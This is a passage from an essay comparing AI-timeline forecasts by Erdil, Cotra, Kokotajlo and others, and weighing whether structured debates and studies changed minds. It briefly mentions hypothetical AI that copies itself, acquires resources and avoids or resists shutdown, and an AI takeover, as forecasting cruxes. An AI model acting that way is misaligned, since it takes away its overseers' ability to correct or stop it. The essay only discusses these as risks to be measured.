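| Skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated continue on trend | late 2027 |
| Each gain in capability keeps adding more speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
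| A simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving AI | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence for 2027. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, much of the revision was unnecessary. The authors wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they had not worked out why their earlier model was so wrong.

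In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely confirmed METR's findings, then objected to how people were using them. He argued that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration and, more fundamentally, that METR studied only AI research. People with long timelines can accept that AI will soon automate that research and still expect a long wait for AI that can do everything else, perhaps because data from other fields is hard to collect. Erdil made the same distinction in 2023, when he said that an AI doing all of a company's research might barely change his forecast for AGI.

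The objection is weaker against the group's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher than against its other forecast, a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

### Erdil's move to 2040

| Milestone | Stated in | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 99% of remote jobs | November 2023 | 40 years, or about 2063 | Habryka's dialogue |
| AI could do any remote job | early 2025 | 30 years, or about 2055 | Epoch AI |
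| AI does "literally everything" that people can do remotely | April 2025 | about 30 years, or 2055 | Patel |
| Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | early 2025 | 35 years, or about 2060 | Epoch AI |
| "Full automation" | November 2026 | 2040 | Patel |

Erdil left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, and has since joined Google DeepMind. The 2025 milestones are slightly harder than the original one, because the last 1% of remote jobs might take a long time to automate.

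"Full automation" could mean all work or only work done on a computer. Both include the remote jobs, so under either meaning his median for the original question would be 2040 or earlier. It could be later only if he meant something narrower, such as the automation of AI research.

In early 2025 he explained his change of mind to Matthew Barnett, an Epoch AI colleague with much shorter timelines. Revenue had been the most informative evidence. He had expected the leading companies' growth to slow as they got bigger, but it had hardly slowed. OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion in 2029 no longer looked implausible to him.

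Better mathematics impressed him much less, because few people work as mathematicians and a scientific project would still have hundreds of other bottlenecks if AI did all its mathematics. He saw far slower progress in carrying out simple plans and adapting them when circumstances change. For example, Claude had been trained on many online guides to an early Pokémon game, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

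Erdil had a theoretical reason to expect this. If nearly everybody is about equally good at a task, evolution has probably optimised people for it, so AI should take longer to match them. Handling objects and getting through an ordinary working day are skills almost everyone has. By contrast, chess programs needed roughly five orders of magnitude more computation, as well as better software, to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion, a range wide enough to suggest that evolution never optimised people for chess. Erdil conceded that the rule has exceptions, and programming may be one of them. People differ enormously in programming ability, yet AI has become valuable there well before it can run errands.

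Barnett asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way". If each revision made Erdil's forecast earlier, he could apparently predict the next one and should make it now. Erdil wasn't sure he had revised often enough to show a bias. He added that before he studied AI, he might have given a median of 200 years until economic growth reached 30% a year.

Erdil's next revision also moved his median earlier, and by a lot, to 2040. Barnett had given 10 to 15 years, or 2035 to 2040, as his own median for 5% growth. The milestones differ, but Erdil's date is at the late end of that range, so in less than two years he has more or less adopted the timeline Barnett invited him to consider.

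A forecaster who repeatedly revises in one direction isn't necessarily biased, though. Someone who thinks progress will probably continue but might hit a serious bottleneck should expect to move their median slightly earlier in most years and much later in an occasional year. Erdil's hedging against a bottleneck would produce this pattern.

Erdil now disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which better AI makes AI research so efficient that AI progresses by many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips and data. He told Patel that this had a 10% to 20% chance of happening over the next three years. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. In 2023 he had said that he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if AI could play one unfamiliar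 kind of game decently. His median is now about 14 years away, compared with 13 years for Cotra's at the time.

### Cotra's shorter timeline

| Milestone | Stated in | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 99% of remote jobs | November 2023 | median 13 years away, about 2037 | Habryka's dialogue |
| No single milestone | early 2025 | "substantially shorter", a little longer than Greenblatt's | her comment on Habryka's dialogue |
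| The leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed | January 2026 | 10% by the end of 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| AI outdoes the world's leading expert in every field | January 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Full automation of AI research, as above | March 2026 | still about 10% by the end of 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |

Cotra's comparison with Greenblatt gives the best clue to her median in early 2025. In his LessWrong review of the dialogue, Greenblatt said he had started with a slightly shorter timeline than Cotra's and was now about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, by geometric mean. Their 2023 medians were 13 and 4 years, so the midpoint is √(4 × 13), or about 7.2 years. The ordinary average would be 8.5, but a geometric mean suits forecasts that differ by a factor because it differs from each median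 by the same factor, here about 1.8.

Counting 7.2 years from the dialogue gives the beginning of 2031, and counting from the review gives early 2032. If Greenblatt instead averaged the waits remaining in January 2025, until late 2027 and late 2036, the average is about 5.8 years, which gives late 2030. Cotra said her timeline felt a little longer than his but that the difference was within the noise from fuzzy definitions. Her median was therefore probably in the early 2030s, about five years earlier than in the dialogue.

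She had changed her mind mainly because of benchmarks she had helped fund. Around the time of the dialogue, she began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to master them in two to three years, because AI had taken about two and a half years to master an earlier set of mathematics problems. By the end of 2024, agents seemed likely to need only one to one and a half years.

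A reader disputed Cotra's claim about tasks lasting several hours. On one of the tests Cotra cited, a set of computer security puzzles, every model in a recent evaluation had failed all ten attempts at nearly every puzzle that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams and that ordinary professionals would take much longer. Cotra's claim may have been somewhat premature, but AI reached that level on METR's tests before the end of 2025.

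She also said she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood, who understood the arguments as well as she did and used AI far more. She did not trust employees of AI companies in the same way. They had plenty of experience, but she thought they reasoned less carefully, and some had wrongly predicted AGI for the early 2020s.

In January 2026 Cotra expected the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once and four of them every time. By March Cotra had raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. She attributed her mistake to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which was based on the trend since 2019. Using the 2025 trend alone, she would have forecast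 54 hours.

She raised her forecast of the time horizon fourfold but kept her 10% forecast for automated research. Several forecasters, including some with shorter timelines than hers, had told her that the 10% looked a bit high, and the new evidence restored her confidence in it. Software engineering is only part of the research, and she thought AI still lagged behind people in judgement and creativity. But she could no longer find any solid trend that ruled out full automation soon. She also suspected that very long tasks might not be a separate obstacle, because people already divide months-long projects into shorter pieces. An AI that can do two weeks of work might be able to manage other AIs doing the rest.

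A constant 10% annual chance from the start of 2026 would add up to 27% by the end of 2028 and reach 50% in 2032. The 27% is close to Greenblatt's own estimate, which he raised during 2026 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Cotra's yearly chance would presumably rise as AI improved, so her actual median for automated research in March was probably earlier than 2032. She has since concluded that AI is dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, which should have moved her median earlier still.

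### How far the gap has closed

The comparison of Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026 assumes that Kokotajlo's median is the end of 2027. The update gives a range of 35% to 65% across all its authors for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them in August, so his median is probably no later than the end of 2027. After the first row, the table mixes milestones, since Kokotajlo's figures are for AGI while Erdil's are for remote jobs and then full automation.

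| | Kokotajlo's wait | Erdil's wait | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 4 years | 40 years | 36 years | 10 |
| April 2025 | 3.2 years | 30 years | 27 years | 9 |
| November 2026 | about 1 year | about 13.6 years | about 12.5 years | about 12 |
| November 2026, if neither had changed his mind | 1 year | 37 years | 36 years | 37 |

The gap between the dates has closed by about two thirds. Almost all of the change is in Erdil's median, since Kokotajlo's is back where it started. The ratio between their waits has hardly changed, but when one wait is very short, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If Kokotajlo's median were the end of 2028, the ratio would be between six and seven.

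Their probabilities for the next few years give a steadier comparison. In 2023 their odds of AGI by 2027 differed by a factor of 16. Patel now reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance, and Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Those odds differ by a factor of at least four. Both agreed that the difference is not huge and that either probability is high enough for the world to need a plan.

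### Did the dialogue change anyone's mind?

None of the three credits the dialogue in these explanations. Greenblatt comes closest, writing in his review that he had moved towards the views Kokotajlo expressed in the dialogue. But a later reply in the same thread, apparently his, attributes the change mostly to faster progress on benchmarks and to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which suggested that developers could scale reinforcement learning a long way.

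The forecasters have influenced one another in other ways. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after talking to Greenblatt. In August 2026, he assumed slower growth in the coding speed-up than his own evidence suggested, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. Cotra also defers to Greenblatt. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached the same date independently.

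They also react to the same news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the medians of prominent forecasters, including these three, though it concedes that its single definition of AGI fits some of their forecasts only loosely. Most forecasters moved their medians earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), many people reconsidered again after METR's report on Anthropic in the autumn, and Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

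When Erdil explained his new median to Barnett in early 2025, he used the dialogue as a record, checking what he had predicted in November 2023 against events. The revenue forecast that changed his view most was one he had written during the three-hour dialogue.

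## Did other written exchanges and structured studies change more minds?

Other exchanges and studies didn't change minds much, as far as anyone measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the most careful attempt, a two-month study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. One side's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the other's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several of the people who changed their forecasts gave recent news as the reason. Less formal exchanges seldom recorded a person's forecast twice, but they help explain why people can argue for days without resolving their disagreements.

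### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Cotra took part in a similar argument two years before the 2023 dialogue. In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would transform the world. The two men then argued about it on Discord, and Cotra joined them. MIRI published the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021) that November.

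Christiano expected AI to develop as other important technologies have. The first versions work badly, people invest more as the technology improves, and by the time it has large effects, it is an industry whose progress is fairly smooth. The atomic bomb was the most sudden precedent he found at all plausible, and it still took years and tens of billions of dollars.

Yudkowsky thought AGI could arrive more like the first aeroplane. The Wright brothers' machine flew where earlier ones had failed, and nobody could have predicted the date by studying carriages and trains. He also doubted that far-sighted investors would make the change gradual. Many more people try to anticipate events in financial markets than in AI, yet he had been reading about the Chinese company Evergrande's troubles for weeks before the markets reacted sharply. He didn't expect AI that was nearly AGI to have nearly as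 much effect, either. He said that someone with 95% of the technology for a self-replicating artificial bacterium doesn't get even 10% of the impact.

According to Cotra, Christiano would accept the comparison with aeroplanes but place the first flight in the past. On this account, early deep-learning systems were AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer, and people were now making the kind of decades-long investment that had turned aeroplanes from a curiosity into an industry. In the same session, which Christiano and colleagues also published, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a huge algorithmic leap was unlikely to happen at the same moment as AI sped up its own development. He already expected the speed-up, but the leap would be a separate surprise, and leaps of that size are rare.

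Cotra often acted as an unofficial moderator. She suspected that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about AI itself than they thought, so she asked each how likely AI was to go from below human level to far above it in two hours, two years, or something in between. Christiano ruled out two hours, because he thought AI that could make that jump in two years would come first. Yudkowsky agreed that it would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

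Christiano's natural guess was that the time needed would halve each year. Going from two years (about 17,500 hours) to two hours would therefore take 13 halvings, or 13 years. On that guess, the slower kind of AI would transform the world long before anyone could build the faster kind.

The discussion did change one of Christiano's estimates. He had put DeepMind's programs for the board game Go five or six years ahead of the previous trend. Yudkowsky questioned his units, so Christiano recalculated in Elo points, a standard measure of playing strength. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaZero, DeepMind's strongest Go program, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and a measurement method that flattered AlphaZero, Christiano settled on about ten years ahead of the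 trend. This favoured Yudkowsky's position, but Christiano still regarded deep learning as a typical growing industry.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had much more trouble finding a bet. Each thought his own view was the normal one and fitted the present world well, so neither expected the next few years to prove him wrong. Cotra suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would improve faster over two or three years than the growth in model size predicted. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on what counted as breaking a trend. He also expected to bet on the same trends as Christiano. If he pointed to one, he said, Christiano would promise to follow it, and Yudkowsky would have to object that the trend was his.

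Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including someone spending $10 trillion to train one model and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. In the comments on his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that he didn't expect the $10 trillion either, at least not until people had dealt with the danger from AI. He did offer a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano admitted that this arrangement was unsatisfying.

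### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally gave probabilities that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano started below 4% and ended at 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He gave only 4% to AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Gold seemed more likely to him because it doesn't require solving every problem, and one of the four contests might happen to suit AI.

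If AI won gold, Yudkowsky's forecast would have been twice as good as Christiano's, or one bit of evidence. If it didn't, Christiano's would have been better by a factor of 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano first suggested that after a gold, observers who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. A reader objected that neither had thought about the question for long and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead. Christiano moved his suggestion to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

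He also said in advance what a gold medal would do to his own views:

| Christiano's forecast | Before | After an AI gold | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | about 40% | 2 |
| A sudden takeoff | 30% | about 50% | 2.3 |

He would move by somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and failed the sixth. According to a comment on Christiano's post, he confirmed the result when the prediction market on the question resolved to yes. The 4% forecast earned Christiano no credit against Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem.

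Christiano had been right that the outcome might depend on an easy year. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the American team's coach rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below on a difficulty scale, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a rating shared by only two other problems in that period. Existing models could already solve problems as hard as the first group, but no system had solved one nearly as hard as the sixth. But the easy year can explain only the timing of the result, because several AI systems got perfect scores a year later.

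The result is also weak evidence about whether progress is smooth or sudden. Christiano had warned that he was only testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was no trend to extend. The progress that followed looks fairly gradual. A Google system solved four of the six problems in 2024, another Google model solved a medium-hard problem from an American contest in May 2025, and gold came that July. So Yudkowsky won his one bit of credit for an advance that happened much as Christiano would expect. Even Yudkowsky had thought a gold unlikely, if we take his figure as 16%.

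### Can language models originate ideas?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen challenged a fellow AI safety researcher, Abram Demski, to explain how anyone could be so sure that AGI was close. The two had already debated it live, and continued in writing on LessWrong, where Demski warned that his replies might be a week apart. Demski gave roughly a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029, and Benson-Tilsen understood him to give a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' existing line of work would lead to AGI by 2030.

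Benson-Tilsen's main argument was that current AI doesn't originate ideas. He said a child works out for itself what a chair is, even though other people already have the concept, and then learns the word for it. Language models, he argued, mostly copy concepts that people have already written down, and the text they learn from leaves out most of the trial and error that produced those concepts. He thought general intelligence probably required several algorithmic ideas, and saw no strong evidence that researchers had most of them.

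Demski began by observing that each model since GPT-1 had written at a higher educational level than the last, from elementary school to graduate school. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, since the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

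He kept his forecast for other reasons. Developers had already gotten past the limit set by human text by rewarding answers that people prefer and by rewarding reasoning that leads to answers a computer can check. He also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which seemed to him slightly original. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a label to pieces it already had.

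They also disagreed about whether originality was necessary. An audience member at the live debate had compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole, in which new weaknesses kept appearing as he found fixes for old ones. Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again, and that AI would only have to get good enough at research to help find the remaining fixes. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would speed up the important work by much more than a factor of two. He said most people never have the kind of idea he meant, so giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many of these ideas.

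One of Demski's examples of a weakness has since become less convincing. When he asked models to prove a new theorem, they typically produced a plausible proof with a basic logical error, and in newer versions the error was only harder to spot. By 2026, AI had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. This is evidence against the broad claim that models fail whenever a problem goes beyond textbook material. It is weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's claim, because a system might solve such a problem by combining known ideas in a way nobody had tried.

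Benson-Tilsen also asked why the forecast was concentrated in the next five years. A constant 10% chance each year would add up to only 41% over that period, and reaching 60% would take about 17% a year. Demski answered that investment in computing power could not keep growing so fast past 2030, so his yearly probability would fall steeply after that. He added that if nothing "crazy" had happened by then, that would be some evidence against deep learning as a route to superintelligence.

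Demski had entered the exchange partly to find out how stable his views were. He wrote that they had been "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". His median estimate for the time until superintelligence was decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. His timelines had also shortened on average, and he credited OpenAI's o1 and the AI 2027 scenario with some of the more recent change.

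Few forecasters admit to this, and it complicates judging a dialogue by whether people changed their minds. Demski already knew roughly what both friends would say. If hearing it again moved his median by decades, he was probably responding to whichever arguments were freshest in his memory rather than to new evidence. He could have averaged the two medians without talking to either friend. A forecast taken right after a conversation would make the conversation look very persuasive, so asking again some months later would be better.

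### Must AI learn its jobs in the real world?

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025, is a conversation between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*. Narayanan is from outside the circle of forecasters who usually argue on LessWrong. He argued that AI must learn to handle unusual situations by doing real tasks in organisations. That takes time, and people are reluctant to let a system practise on them when its mistakes have serious consequences.

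Cotra asked what would happen if skills transferred well from games, code and simulations, where experience is easy to generate. She imagined that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. She also thought AI was unreliable mainly because it was still worse than humans at noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If developers fixed those two weaknesses, they might not need to work through every rare failure in every job.

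Narayanan informally tested each new model by playing rock-paper-scissors over chat. He let the model go first and won every time. When he asked why he was so good, the model's answer would be something like an ability to read robot minds. One of OpenAI's newer reasoning models correctly identified that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but still made mistakes about taking turns. He doubted that better reasoning could make up for such a poor grasp of context, and said an experiment showing otherwise would shift his view.

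Neither of them gave a date or a probability, and neither reported moving. But Cotra got Narayanan to name several kinds of evidence that would change his mind:

- An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, would be "super convincing".
- A general personal assistant that worked well enough to use in 2025 or 2026 would be a big shift.
- So would a look inside AI companies that showed staff quickly handing AI broad authority, including over procurement and large sums of money.

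By August 2026, neither the wedding planner nor the general assistant had clearly arrived, so those tests have given Narayanan no reason to change his mind. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the closest match to the look inside a company, but Narayanan had agreed to change his mind in response to something broader than faster research. He also predicted that the effect on everyone else would be gradual, whatever happened inside AI companies.

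Cotra noticed that they were partly answering different questions, so both could be right. He was thinking about how long AI would take to spread through every occupation, including the most cautious ones, while she was thinking about the first place it could have explosive consequences, which might be inside an AI company or in the hands of a criminal.

Narayanan also criticised the narrow yes-or-no questions that forecasters usually like, because they are easy to settle but may reveal little about the views behind them. This criticism fits the Olympiad bet. He suggested collecting many indicators for each worldview and using human judgement to decide which worldview fits reality better, though the judges will probably have a worldview too. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, a reader's summary, reports that their main points were surprisingly hard to compress, partly because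 Narayanan's claims depended so much on their context.

### A study that measured its participants

The Forecasting Research Institute's study was about the risk from AI, not timelines. It grew out of a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records) argued about threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side materially moved the other, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Critics thought the superforecasters might not have heard the best arguments or spent long enough on them.

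The researchers tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They paid the participants by the hour and gave the sceptics extra reading and sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

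Everyone gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant that either humanity would go extinct, or its population or economic output would collapse for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
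| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The sceptics' median forecast went up while their mean went down, so there was no clear shift in either direction as a group. The concerned group did shift, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts said it was because governments and the public had started taking AI seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of the others had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The sixth gave no reason. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there was no comparison group to show how much the news alone would have changed their forecasts.

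The two medians started a factor of about 330 apart in odds and ended a factor of about 210 apart. Even four stages of imagined rapid progress didn't close the factor-of-16 gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023, so a few weeks of argument were much less likely to close this larger one.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, said that he couldn't yet state Demski's view in a way that held up to his own questions. The study suggests that the two might have kept disagreeing even if he could.

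The two sides also agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Although the study wasn't about timelines, this difference accounts for some of the disagreement about what will happen by 2100.

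### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned the 33 most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

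Arithmetic limits what any crux can do, so this result is not necessarily a failure. In an invented example, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give a certain event a 20% chance. If it happens, they will move to 45% and 5%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0%. The gap will then be either 40 points or 20, and the average, weighted by the chances, is 24, the same as before. Each person's present forecast is already the average of their possible future ones, so if both give the event the same chance, they can't expect the gap to shrink on average.

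The expected gap between two forecasters can shrink if they also disagree about whether the event will happen. Suppose the worried forecaster gives it a 50% chance and the sceptic 10%. The worried forecaster's risk estimate would move to 35% if the event happened and 15% if it didn't, and the sceptic's to 5.5% or 0.5%. An observer who averages their probabilities of the event to 30% should expect the gap to fall from 24 points to 19. Kokotajlo and Erdil's agreement over dinner was a good test for this reason.

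Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted nearly the same events up to shortly before AGI, so almost nothing that happened before then could bring their views closer together.

The most useful events also differed between the two groups. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about whether lethal technologies appeared or AI actually sought power. Economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which timeline forecasters mostly argue about, were weak cruxes for both groups, so someone could fully accept Kokotajlo's dates and still think the risk was low.

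### Comparing the formats

The Institute's study recorded private forecasts at the start and the end, each person's reasons for changing, and how well they understood the other side. The 2023 dialogue recorded only the starting forecasts. Organisers who collect a second set should also ask for reasons, because without them a reader of the Institute's study would have credited the discussions with changes that participants attributed to the news.

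Participants in forum dialogues use their real names, so readers can compare what Erdil said in 2023 with what he said in 2026 and ask him to explain the difference. The study gave its participants aliases, which let them speak more freely but keeps readers from following "Gus" or "Stella" to their later writing. Dialogues also preserve the order of an argument. Readers can see Demski give up a point but keep his forecast, or Christiano double an estimate after a question about units, neither of which a table of medians would show.

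The results of both formats could depend on who took part. The Institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. People with moderate views might have changed their minds more easily. Dialogues depend on who is willing to spend hours arguing in public, and Cotra took part in three of those described here. Her habit of asking people what would change their minds may account for some of the format's apparent strength.

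Academics who have done joint research with their opponents report more changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can often run an experiment to see who was right, but people arguing about AI in 2040 or 2100 have to wait.

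One of the most informative cruxes for both groups in the study was whether their own peers would become more or less worried by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that if someone they trust changed their mind, people would take it as a sign of important new information. That is sensible if the trusted person has looked at the evidence independently. But if that person is also deferring to someone else, as Cotra and Kokotajlo both partly defer to Greenblatt, one person's judgement can move a whole group, and each member will see the others' movement as confirmation.

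People disagree about how far sceptics should defer to those who have studied AI for longer. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The commenter added that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, unlike people who have devoted their careers to AI risk. Another commenter thought that the worried side needed longer arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while the sceptics only had to point out that nothing similar had happened before.

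However, the superforecasters' record on AI is not a strong reason to defer to them. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

Careful wording didn't remove the problem of vague questions either. The researchers give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried participant may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines some harmless behaviour that technically meets the definition. Both could say yes to the same question in 2030 and learn different things from it. Kokotajlo and Erdil had the same trouble with the AI coworker in stage 4 of the 2023 scenario, but three years later they were able to ask each other what they had meant.
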